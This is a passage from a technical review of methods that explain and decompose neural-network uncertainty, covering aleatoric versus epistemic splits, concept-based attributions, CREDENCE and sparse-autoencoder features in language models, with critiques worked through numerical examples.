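- The decoder's directions stay at right angles to one another.

The decoder is linear, so e′ is a sum of vectors, one for each of the code's 100 dimensions. If r_d is the vector for dimension d, its score is its inner product with the change that the VAE made:

score of d = r_d · (e′ − e)

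For example, if the change is (2, −1), a dimension that contributes (3, 0) scores 6 and one that contributes (0, 1) scores −1. The method adds up the vectors of the top-scoring dimensions and scores each word by how closely its representation matches that sum.

These scores identify the words that resemble the change the VAE makes to raise the entropy, but that change may differ from what made the original classifier uncertain. Li and colleagues justify the procedure by splitting the prediction error into label noise and epistemic uncertainty. They reason that if the total error is fixed, more noise means less epistemic uncertainty, and they estimate the noise from the entropy of the model's output. But changing a model's output doesn't change how noisy the labels are, so higher entropy alone doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty is lower.

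One of their examples does test the original classifier. The method highlighted the phrase "itchy trigger fingers" in a complaint about forum moderators. Replacing the phrase with mask tokens lowered the uncertainty and changed the predicted emotion, and replacing it with more common words also made the prediction more confident. This supports the explanation for that comment, but they don't report how often such replacements lower the uncertainty.

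A broader test is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues removed the code's dimensions in groups of ten, ranked by score, and expected the uncertainty to fall when they removed the top groups. They report an "increasing trend" in entropy on three of four data sets. This fits their expectation if it means that entropy rises along the chart from the most influential group to the least, but contradicts it if it means that removing the top groups raised the entropy. The fourth data set, which has only two labels, didn't show the same pattern.

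The inserted VAE also brought the classifiers' confidence closer to their accuracy in most comparisons. With BERT, a widely used language model, the average gap between the two fell from 5.4 to 3.3 percentage points on a set of 27 emotions. But a network can become less overconfident and still highlight the wrong words.

Li and colleagues found that the removal test no longer showed a clear pattern when they dropped the requirement that the directions be perpendicular. However, this requirement can't determine which directions are correct, because a rotated set of perpendicular directions also meets it.

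A simpler method may be enough for some texts. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* uses an ordinary explanation of a text classifier's label to look for words that counted against that label. It finds that these words make the prediction uncertain. If a review contains "superb" and "tedious" and the classifier labels it positive, "tedious" would be the source of the uncertainty. This method needs no extra network, but it would miss uncertainty that arises because a text contains little evidence for any label.

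### One uncertainty for each group of inputs

*Why have a Unified Predictive Uncertainty?* (Sarawgi, Zulfikar and colleagues, 2020) uses "disentangle" in another sense, to mean separating uncertainty by input group, such as sound and text. Some groups come from clustering correlated input features and others from human experts, but they aren't learned factors. The method also doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

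Their deep split ensemble gives each group its own branch of a network. The branches jointly predict one mean μ, and each predicts its own variance. With two groups, training minimises the average of

[log σ₁² + (y − μ)²/σ₁²] + [log σ₂² + (y − μ)²/σ₂²]

This is the formula that Iversen and colleagues use for learned noise, repeated for each group. Five such networks form the ensemble.

The group variances look like shares of the total uncertainty, but they aren't. Both brackets contain the same error, so each branch learns to predict the whole squared error from its own inputs. Suppose group A determines whether the noise has a variance of 1 or 9, with equal chance, and group B is irrelevant. If the network has learned the mean perfectly, the variances are:

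| Case | True variance | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Noisy | 9 | 9 | 5 |

B's branch can't distinguish the two cases, so it predicts the average variance of 5 in both. This makes B appear to be the larger source of uncertainty in the quiet case, although it has nothing to do with the noise. Comparing each group's variance with that group's own average gives a better answer, because A's variance is 4 below or above its average, while B's always equals its average. The spread in the five networks' predicted means adds the same amount to every group's variance, so the method doesn't divide that part among the groups.

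When Sarawgi and colleagues added noise to a feature in one group, the entropy rose only for that group. This is not very surprising, because each variance branch receives only its own inputs. In a more informative experiment, they predicted cognitive test scores from recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The three input groups covered the interviewer's interventions, disfluencies such as pauses, and acoustic properties of the voice. They trained the ensemble only on women and tested it on men. The entropy rose significantly for the acoustic group and changed little for the other two.

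This result is sensible because men's and women's voices differ. A single uncertainty score would have shown only that something was unfamiliar. The result still doesn't show whether pitch or some other acoustic property was responsible. The split can also reduce accuracy. On simulated robot-arm data, the split version's typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary deep ensemble, although it was more accurate on several other data sets.

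### Concepts that explain why a prediction is uncertain

Roberts and colleagues, whose method found wolf-like features behind the uncertain "Samoyed" label, learn concepts from the data instead of choosing input groups in advance. They use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate each input's total entropy, then fit two overlapping bell curves to the entropies of the whole data set. The curve with the higher mean represents the uncertain inputs, and the other the certain ones.

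The method explains f, the probability that an input belongs to the uncertain group. It therefore always finds an uncertain group, even if the classifier is fairly certain about every input. Because f is a probability, it also flattens out at high entropies. If f is 0.99 at 2 bits and nearly 1 at 3 bits, a concept that adds the third bit will hardly change f.

Roberts and colleagues separate the uncertain inputs from the certain ones and cut them into patches. They then apply non-negative matrix factorisation to each group, which describes each patch as a sum of a few recurring patterns and gives each group its own dictionary of concepts. A concept in the uncertain dictionary doesn't necessarily cause uncertainty, since it may only appear alongside the cause, as grass may in a photograph of a wolf.

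To measure how much each concept matters, they use total Sobol indices. The method randomly changes the strengths of the concepts in an input and records how much f varies. If w_k is the strength of concept k, its total index is

T_k = average of Var(f | all strengths except w_k) / Var(f)

The top of the fraction is the variance that remains when only concept k can still change. A simpler version, the first-order index, measures the effect of concept k on its own:

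S_k = Var(average of f given w_k) / Var(f)

Suppose f is 1 when smeared edges and grey fur are both present and 0 otherwise, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The variance of f is 3/16. If fur is present, varying the edges gives f a variance of 1/4, and if it is absent, the edges have no effect. The average is 1/8, which is 2/3 of the variance of f, so the edges have a total index of 2/3, and by symmetry so does the fur. The first-order indices are 1/3 each, and the remaining 1/3 comes from the interaction, which counts towards both totals.

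The total indices therefore add up to 4/3 in this case, which breaks conservation. They also have no sign, so a concept that makes the classifier more certain can get the same score as one that makes it less certain. This means a concept can be important for uncertainty without being a source of it.

### Separating noisy pictures from unfamiliar ones

Roberts and colleagues used the concepts to decide which uncertain pictures were worth adding to the training data. They took 1,000 photographs of ten dog breeds and damaged 10% of them with noise or blur. They then added 150 pictures from classes the network had never seen. They wanted to keep the unfamiliar pictures and discard the damaged ones.

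Someone using the method would look through the uncertain concepts, pick out those that show noise, and discard the pictures where they are strongest. To imitate that person, Roberts and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise noise in patches described by their concepts. They compared the result with discarding the pictures that had the highest uncertainty. The scores below, averaged over 20 runs, are areas under a curve that tracks the share of useful pictures as the method keeps more of them, and higher is better:

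| Damage | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part | Concept importance | Concept strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 79.6 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 77.2 | 76.7 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.3 | 70.8 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Motion blur | 77.5 | 80.4 | 87.0 | 89.2 |
| Radial blur | 82.2 | 73.1 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| Wave noise | 80.8 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Average | 79.9 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 88.4 |

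The concepts did better on average than the uncertainty scores, but the comparison is uneven because the small classifier was trained to recognize noise and the scores were not. A fairer baseline would be the same kind of classifier trained on the network's ordinary activations, which would show whether the concepts themselves add anything.

The best result, 88.4, comes from how strongly the noise concepts appear in a picture, regardless of whether they affect f, so it doesn't depend on explaining the uncertainty. Using their Sobol indices instead lowers the average to 86.1. Roberts and colleagues suspect this is because changing one concept in a very uncertain picture barely changes its uncertainty, which is the flattening problem described above. The test mainly shows that the concepts can distinguish noise from unfamiliar content, which is useful for choosing training data but is weaker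 evidence about what caused the entropy.

A second experiment tested whether concepts could help decide which predictions to reject. Of 1,000 pictures, 40% came from unfamiliar classes. Roberts and colleagues found each picture's strongest concept and first rejected the pictures whose strongest concept came from the uncertain dictionary, in order of f. Over 20 runs, this gave a statistically significant improvement in overall accuracy on the remaining pictures compared with rejecting by entropy. Using the concepts alone worked better at medium rejection rates but worse at high ones.

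### Do the concepts belong to the classifier?

A concept can describe a picture well even if the classifier doesn't use it. In the noise experiment, Roberts and colleagues took the concepts from a frozen ResNet50 and trained the dog-breed classifier on top of it, so the concepts come from features that the classifier uses. However, their general procedure allows concepts from any suitable pretrained model, and they don't specify which model supplied the concepts for the rejection experiment. If it was a different model from the one the classifier was built on, the concepts could show that a picture is unusual even if the classifier ignored whatever made it so.

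They also used the classifier's own features in a text experiment, where BERT predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The most important concept among uncertain "physician" predictions responded to female pronouns, but also to terms such as "co-founder". Its correlation with the gender labels was 0.3, the highest of any concept. That accounts for only 9% of the variance, so "gender" is at best a partial name for it.

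Roberts and colleagues then removed the concept and ran the occupation classifier again. Some predictions changed, including those for many professors and chiropractors whom BERT had wrongly labelled as physicians. A measure of how equally the classifier treats men and women improved by 0.0027, while correcting every false "physician" label would have improved it by 0.0069. This shows that the concept affected the classifier's predictions. They don't report whether the uncertainty fell, which a test of the uncertainty explanation would need to measure.

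Another way to ensure that the concepts belong to the classifier is to build them into its last layer. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) replaces that layer with one in which features can only add evidence for a label and most weights are zero. Both the features and the weights have probability distributions, so the layer can also estimate uncertainty. On ImageNet, its features scored higher on a measure of separation than those of an ordinary ResNet50, and its uncertainty estimates distinguished right from wrong predictions slightly better than Monte Carlo dropout (77.7 against 76.5).

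Hu and colleagues don't attribute the uncertainty to the features, though. In one picture that the network was very uncertain about, it labelled a wine bottle "red wine", and an explanation of the label highlighted a glass of wine in the background. The glass explains the mistake and may also explain the uncertainty, but only attributing the uncertainty itself could show whether it does. Concept bottleneck models go further by making every prediction from concepts that people have named in advance.

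### Causes, and sources missing from the code

A learned factor can correlate with a classifier's uncertainty without causing it. Suppose a set of photographs includes many taken at dusk, which are both dark and blurred. A disentangled code has a unit for lighting, and the classifier's entropy is high whenever that unit is low. If decoding the same pictures with brighter lighting leaves the entropy at 0.8 bits, while sharpening them lowers it to 0.2, the blur is responsible. Comparing averages alone would wrongly identify lighting as the source.

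Changing one factor and running the classifier again is therefore better evidence than a correlation. CLUE changes several factors at once, so some of the changes may be unnecessary. The "itchy trigger fingers" test changes one phrase, and Sobol indices measure the effect of changing concepts inside a network. Antorán and colleagues explicitly make no causal assumptions about how inputs depend on one another. In a loan application, CLUE could raise someone's income while leaving their savings unchanged. The result shows how the model responds to the altered application, not what would happen if the person got a better job.

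Even a successful intervention doesn't show how to fix the problem. If covering the wolf's head makes the dog-breed classifier certain, the head contributed to the uncertainty, but the label "Samoyed" is still wrong. In their eyeglasses experiment, Bley and colleagues tested a fix by adding the missing kind of picture to the training data, and the disagreement fell.

None of these methods can name a source that its code or dictionary doesn't represent. Suppose a crack in a camera lens raises the classifier's entropy to 0.9 bits, and the VAE's training data included no images taken through a cracked lens. Its decoder may redraw the picture without the crack, which lowers the entropy to 0.3. CLUE then adjusts the code, which lowers the entropy further to 0.1. The total reduction is 0.8 bits, but only 0.2 came from changing the code. Attributing all 0.8 to the units that changed would wrongly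 include the 0.6 that came from removing the crack, which none of those units represents.

Antorán and colleagues observed a similar effect when they passed uncertain digits through small VAEs. The entropy fell significantly before the search had changed anything, so the highlighted differences showed what the VAE couldn't reproduce, not what had made the classifier uncertain. Larger VAEs preserved more of the uncertainty and needed smaller changes to remove it. For an input unlike anything in the training data, CLUE returns the nearest familiar example, so the letter A might turn into a 4. The comparison shows how the letter differs from a 4, but no unit in the code stands for "letter".

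One safeguard is to measure the uncertainty again after rebuilding the input but before changing any factor, and to report the difference as a separate entry, like the error term of a sparse autoencoder. In the lens example, that entry would be 0.6 bits, three times the total for all the named factors. The same check would work for a concept dictionary, by rebuilding the activations from the concepts alone and measuring how much of the classifier's entropy remains. Roberts and colleagues don't report this figure, so the wolf's head, fur and legs could account for most of the uncertainty about the "Samoyed" or only a small part of it.

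## Can uncertainty from noise be separated from uncertainty from lack of knowledge?

An engineer who knows that a wolf's head made a classifier uncertain still needs to know whether the uncertainty is epistemic (from lack of knowledge) or aleatoric (from noise or ambiguity) before deciding whether to collect more wolf pictures. Researchers call separating these two kinds of uncertainty "disentangling", the same term they use for separating features.

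*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) describes two photographs that a network can't classify. One shows an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network, which a person might recognise. In the other, something hides the object, so asking a person won't help and a new picture is needed. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) proposes different responses for text: collecting more training data when epistemic uncertainty is high, asking a person when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and declining to answer when both are high.

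The two proposals call for human review in opposite cases. De Jong and colleagues want someone who knows more than the network, while Mukherjee and colleagues want someone to make a judgement call about an ambiguous text. The kind of uncertainty alone therefore doesn't determine the response, but both proposals need estimates that distinguish the two kinds.

### Testing the standard estimates

The usual method, called the information-theoretic approach, splits an ensemble's entropy into the members' average entropy and their disagreement. An alternative, called Gaussian logits, works with the raw scores that a network converts to probabilities. Each member outputs a mean and a variance for every score, and the law of total variance gives an aleatoric and an epistemic variance. To express each variance as an entropy, the method draws random scores with that variance around the average mean,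 converts them to probabilities, and takes the entropy of the average probabilities.

This last step has a weakness. Suppose there are only two labels, with equal average scores, and all the members agree exactly. The epistemic variance is zero, but equal scores give a 50/50 prediction, so the "epistemic" entropy is still 1 bit.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori extended the Gaussian-logits approach to several kinds of network in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022). They first tested the corresponding method of separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in numerical predictions, using a curve whose noise grows with x and 1,000 training points with x between 0 and 10. For x between 10 and 15, ensembles predicted constant noise, although the true noise kept growing. Monte Carlo dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty where data were plentiful.

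They then trained networks to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people. For the five test pictures with the most ambiguous labels, Flipout, which draws random weights from a learned distribution, gave an estimate of zero for epistemic uncertainty. They concluded that the two uncertainty estimates interact and that ensembles separate them best. The tests are small, and much of the evidence comes from inspecting charts and examples.

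*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering nineteen methods. Twelve of them produce a range of predictions for each input, so the information-theoretic formula can split their uncertainty into a part from noise and a part from lack of knowledge. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 would mean that both parts rank the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

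Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also relatively rare in ImageNet, so networks have less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary uncertainty of a single network and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a picture's representation is from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted pictures, and its estimates were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about a picture's label.

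This suggests that two estimates are easier to separate when they come from different calculations. However, the Mahalanobis method was trained on the same corruptions used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level more severe.

### Measuring leakage between the estimates

De Jong and colleagues object to using the correlation between the two uncertainty estimates to judge how well they are separated. If the true uncertainties are correlated in a data set, accurate estimates of them will be too. De Jong and colleagues instead change one kind of uncertainty at a time and check that only the matching estimate changes.

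To change epistemic uncertainty, they retrain a network on between 1% and 100% of the data. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they randomly swap the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples. The true amounts can't be observed, so the fall in accuracy in each experiment stands in for the rise in uncertainty. If u_a and u_e are the estimates and U_a and U_e the true amounts, their uncertainty disentanglement error is

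error = ¼ ( |ρ(u_a, U_a) − 1| + |ρ(u_e, U_e) − 1| + |ρ(u_a, U_e)| + |ρ(u_e, U_a)| )

where ρ is a correlation. The first two terms check that each estimate follows its own kind of uncertainty, and the others check that it ignores the other kind. Zero is a perfect score. The averages over two image data sets, one table of wine measurements and one set of brain signals were:

| Method | Gaussian logits | Information-theoretic |
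|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| DropConnect (drops weights, not units) | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Flipout | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.59 | 0.43 |

A method that didn't separate the uncertainties, and just reported the total under both names, would have an error of 0.5 if the total followed accuracy perfectly. It would pass the two checks on each estimate's own kind of uncertainty and fail the other two. Every Gaussian-logits version does worse than this, and the information-theoretic versions do only somewhat better.

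de Jong and colleagues also trained a deep ensemble on ImageNet from scratch, and its error was 0.248. Nearly all of this came from one term. The epistemic estimate rose with lack of data and barely responded to label noise, with a correlation of 0.015. But the aleatoric estimate also responded to lack of data, with a correlation of 0.947. An engineer could therefore interpret a change in this ensemble's epistemic estimate more safely than a change in its aleatoric one.

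Pretraining made the separation worse. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble whose three members started from the same pretrained weights had an error of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for one trained from scratch. The pretrained ensemble's estimates of epistemic uncertainty were very low, perhaps because its members began as identical networks. Mucsányi and colleagues used a pretrained network on ImageNet, which may have raised the correlations they measured. Pretraining can't fully explain those correlations, though, because the CIFAR-10 networks in their benchmark were trained from scratch, according to de Jong and colleagues.

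The two studies also measure different things. The disentanglement error compares averages over a whole test set, while the ImageNet correlations compare individual pictures. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble could respond correctly on average and still give a misleading split for a particular picture.

### Why the estimates move together

Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose two ensemble members give raw scores for "wolf" that always differ by 1, and compare a confident case with an uncertain one:

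| Raw scores | Probability of "wolf" | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 3.5 | 0.989 and 0.971 | 0.139 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.956 | 0.044 |

The members' raw scores differ by the same amount in both rows, but the epistemic estimate is about 14 times as large in the bottom row. Near certainty, a change in score barely changes the probability, so both estimates shrink. With two labels, the total can't exceed 1 bit, so if the aleatoric part is 1 bit, the epistemic part has to be zero. The formula therefore can't show both kinds of uncertainty for a photograph that is hopelessly blurred and also of an unfamiliar animal.

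Noise and lack of knowledge can lead to the same prediction. The best forecast for a fair coin is 50/50, and so is the best forecast for a coin with either two heads or two tails if nobody has seen which. The uncertainty is aleatoric for the fair coin and epistemic for the other. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Tomov and colleagues that no calculation based only on the final prediction can tell such cases apart.

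An ensemble could get around this if half its members predicted heads and half predicted tails. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that training can remove this disagreement. When networks learn from many problems of this kind, the 50/50 forecast gives the lowest average loss, so every well-trained member learns to make it. In an experiment with eight small networks, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

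Young also studied linear models with more weights than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The disagreement among an ensemble's members then depends on their random starting weights. Doubling the spread of those weights quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the data and the problem stay the same.

### When noise and weights are interchangeable

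In the Bayesian neural network of Depeweg and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty comes from the weights, and most of the aleatoric uncertainty comes from an extra random input, z. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) shows that the data may not determine whether the weights or z explain an observation.

Their simplest example has a single unit. For positive values it computes W(x + z), where x is the ordinary input and W is the weight. For any nonzero number C, one can replace the weight and the noise with

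W′ = W/C

z′ = (C − 1)x + Cz

and get the same output. Take W = 2, x = 3 and z = 1, which give 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. With C = ½, the new weight is 4 and the new noise is −1, which give 4 × (3 − 1) = 8. The observation can't distinguish the two explanations, but they predict different things. For a new example with x = 3 and no noise, the original weight predicts 6 and the new one predicts 12.

More data doesn't solve this, because every new example comes with its own unknown z. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the most probable combination of weight and noise values becomes more likely to be wrong as the data grow. A wrong combination can be more probable under the model because its noise values are smaller on average. But those values also depend on x, which violates the model's assumption that they don't. Yacoby and colleagues therefore add training penalties that make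 the noise follow its assumed distribution and stay independent of x. This improved predictions and uncertainty estimates on artificial and real data.

The usual split works under certain conditions. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) explains that the aleatoric estimate converges to the true noise if the model can represent the true process, the data can identify its parameters, and the distribution over parameters narrows to the correct values. The paper's method splits the uncertainty of a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. It adds to the prompt invented questions with the model's own possible answers, then measures the entropy that remains in the prediction of interest.

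The paper proves that the remaining entropy is never below the model's aleatoric uncertainty, so the method searches for the questions that reduce this entropy most. The size of that reduction is a minimum estimate of the epistemic uncertainty. The proof assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is often untrue of language models, so the method shuffles the examples and averages the results.

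### Are there really two categories?

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the difficulty lies in the categories themselves, because each term now covers several different quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, can refer to the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the average entropy of the predictions made by a model's members, or the entropy that the model's prediction would have after unlimited data. These quantities can all differ, especially if the model is wrong.

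They propose to start from a decision instead. The cost of a wrong decision determines how to measure uncertainty. If the cost is the squared error of a single guess, the measure is variance, and if it is the logarithmic loss of a probability forecast, the measure is entropy. One can then define

reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

This definition also requires a learning method and a rule for collecting the data. If a photographer only visits dog shows, uncertainty about wolves may never fall, but it should fall if the photographer also visits zoos.

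On this view, the mutual information that researchers call epistemic uncertainty is only an estimate of the reducible uncertainty, and it can be very inaccurate when data are scarce. Bickford Smith and colleagues interpret the correlations reported in 2022 and 2024 as estimation errors. They still find mutual information useful for choosing the next example to label, because in their experiments it tracks what the model will learn from one more example better than it tracks what the model will eventually learn.

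Young proves that the standard definition and the standard measure contradict each other. The counterexample is like a machine with two buttons. Each press of button A turns on a red or green light at random. Button B always turns on the same colour, which the factory chose by tossing a coin. All the training data come from button A, and the task is to predict button B's colour.

Knowing the factory's choice would remove all the uncertainty, so the whole 1 bit counts as epistemic when measured by mutual information. But it isn't epistemic under the definition "reducible with more training data", because pressing button A a million times won't reduce it. A single press of button B would remove it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only a different source of data would reduce.

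The usual reply is that the two kinds of uncertainty are clearly distinct once the model is specified. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random in most models but predictable in one that includes the coin's exact physical state. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that the two kinds can be told apart only for a given model and data. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional input features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

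Adding an input feature can also increase epistemic uncertainty. In an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), two classes overlap when plotted along one feature but separate when a second is added. Aleatoric uncertainty falls, but epistemic uncertainty rises because the same examples leave more of the enlarged space empty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that some noise does not depend on the choice of model, because some physical theories have randomness built into them.

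Under this reply, the same uncertainty can still change category when the model changes, which is much of the objection. The reply answers Young only if "reducible" means reducible by some possible data, and Young argues that engineers don't use the idea this way in practice. Many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, which would never resolve the question about button B.

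*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) recommends choosing uncertainty estimates for a specific task, such as deciding when to decline to answer, without necessarily calling them aleatoric or epistemic. This fits the example of the hidden object, where taking a new picture reduces supposedly irreducible uncertainty because it was irreducible only for someone limited to the old picture.

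### Concept bottlenecks and CREDENCE

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from an input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be good food, good service, pleasant ambiance and acceptable noise level. Someone can read the predicted concepts and correct a wrong one, which changes the final answer. But people have to choose the concepts and label examples of each.

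An ordinary concept bottleneck gives each concept a single probability. For the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose", it might give good service 60%. This could mean that the model has seen few phrases like "I suppose", or that the writer's opinion really is unclear. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues designed CREDENCE to distinguish the two:

1. A pretrained language model, whose own weights stay fixed, turns the review into a representation.
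2. Five small networks, called heads, each predict a probability for every concept. They differ in size and dropout rate, which makes them less likely to make the same mistakes.
3. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval for each concept.
4. The variance of the five probabilities is the concept's epistemic uncertainty.
5. A separate output predicts the concept's aleatoric uncertainty. It learns to do this from disagreement among human annotators.
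6. A linear classifier predicts the review's overall sentiment from the average probability of each concept.

Suppose the heads give probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 for good service. The average is 0.6, the interval is 0.5 to 0.7 and the variance is 0.004. If they instead give 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is still 0.6, but the interval is 0.2 to 0.9 and the variance is 0.06. An ordinary concept bottleneck could output 0.6 in both cases.

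The main test used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews in which several people labelled each concept as positive, negative or unknown. With the small language model DistilBERT, CREDENCE's aleatoric scores correlated at 0.742 with the annotators' disagreement, compared with at most 0.356 for the other methods. CREDENCE was 68.2% accurate, compared with 71.1% for a deep ensemble. A version based on the larger model RoBERTa had a correlation of 0.785 and was 71.6% accurate, so the method doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

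The comparison is uneven because CREDENCE's aleatoric output was trained on disagreement labels. Without that output, the RoBERTa version's correlation fell to 0.356, the same as the best baseline. When the output learned to predict noise without disagreement labels, the correlation was 0.523, so well over half of the improvement came from the labels.

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues also measure "disagreement" in an unusual way in this test, as the share of annotators who answered "unknown". If a review never mentions the noise level and all the annotators answer "unknown", the review gets the highest possible disagreement score even though they agree completely. The review "Been there many times." received an aleatoric score of 0.98, although it is more uninformative about the restaurant than ambiguous. The output may reflect missing information more than conflicting judgements.

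The epistemic scores did less well. Their correlation with the model's errors was 0.251 for DistilBERT and 0.287 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.201 for a deep ensemble. They did help to sort reviews when combined with the aleatoric scores:

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Suggested response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Accept the answer | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
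| Low | High | Ask a person | 85.7% |
| High | High | Decline to answer | 65.3% |

The model was most accurate on the reviews it would send to a person. Having a person check these reviews makes sense if the aim is to respect differences of opinion, but a company trying to reduce errors would do better to have people check the reviews with high epistemic uncertainty.

Another experiment replaced the most uncertain concepts with their correct values, but its results are too inconsistent to show which concepts are most worth correcting. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, choosing concepts by aleatoric uncertainty reportedly improved accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for epistemic uncertainty. But the models' reported accuracy on SST-2 was already about 90%, so it could rise by only about 10 points. The experiment also reportedly replaced the top five concepts on CEBaB, which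 has only four.

CREDENCE's scores describe how uncertain each concept is, not how much it contributes to uncertainty about the final answer. A small extension could measure the contribution. Each head's concept probabilities can pass through the linear classifier separately, and the covariance method of Bley and colleagues then applies directly. If w_k is the weight of concept k and p_k its probability, the score for a pair of concepts is

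R_kl = w_k w_l Cov(p_k, p_l)

Suppose the noise level has a variance of 0.06 and a weight of 0.1, while food has a variance of 0.004 and a weight of 2. On their own, the noise level contributes 0.0006 to the variance of the classifier's score and food contributes 0.016, about 27 times as much, even though the noise level is the more uncertain concept. The concepts here are already matched across the separate heads, because every head predicts the same named concepts.

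### Separation by design

CREDENCE is one example of what Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues call structural separation. The model has a separate output for each kind of uncertainty, rather than one prediction that is split afterwards. The outputs have their own weights, learn from different targets and don't affect each other's training. In the researchers' main design, the epistemic output learns to predict how wrong the model is about a concept, and the aleatoric output the entropy of the annotators' answers. If three of five people choose "positive" and two choose "unknown", that entropy is 0.67 nats. If all five choose "unknown", it is zero, so this measure avoids the problem with CREDENCE's measure of disagreement.

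Across five text data sets, the correlation between the two outputs was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Part of this reduction comes from a penalty for correlation during training. Without the penalty, the correlation on CEBaB was 0.12 to 0.23, so most of the reduction comes from using separate outputs and targets.

A low correlation doesn't show that either output measures the right thing, since two columns of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues make the same point and test the meaning of each output separately. On CEBaB, the aleatoric output had a correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' entropy, compared with 0.41 for a deep ensemble. In runs without the penalty that varied the amount of training data, the correlation was only about 0.35 to 0.36. On two sets of ambiguous questions, where the researchers estimated the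 true spread of answers from a large body of text, it was 0.45 and 0.42. The paper is inconsistent about whether the aleatoric output was also trained on those estimates, so it is unclear how independent this test is.

The epistemic output was better than standard methods at finding errors on ambiguous questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on low-ambiguity questions and 0.65 on high-ambiguity ones. A deep ensemble's score fell from 0.73 to 0.53.

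The researchers also sorted 500 questions into the same four groups as CREDENCE. The separated model put 263 in the two groups where one uncertainty is high and the other low, while semantic entropy, a standard method that measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, put only 105 there. Accuracy differed between those two groups by about the same amount for both methods, 17 points for the separated model and 18 for semantic entropy, so the separated model's advantage was that its distinction applied to more questions.

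Structural separation assumes that each training target measures the intended kind of uncertainty, but the epistemic target partly measures noise. Suppose 60% of people would call a review of the service positive, and the model predicts exactly 60%. There is nothing more to learn about how people would answer, so the model's epistemic uncertainty should be zero. But if the recorded label is "positive", the prediction's error is 0.4, and the epistemic output is trained to include uncertainty that comes from disagreement among annotators.

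## Which features inside language models carry uncertainty?

The structurally separated models have a built-in output for each kind of uncertainty. Ordinary language models have no such outputs, so researchers look for signs of uncertainty in their internal activity. Some study single neurons or directions in a layer's activity, and others study the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract from that activity. Most of these studies measure entropy, errors or refusals to answer, and don't separate noise in the data from lack of knowledge.

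### Features for known and unknown names

Language models often invent facts about people or films they know nothing about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE features that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they then calculated

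unknown-name score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

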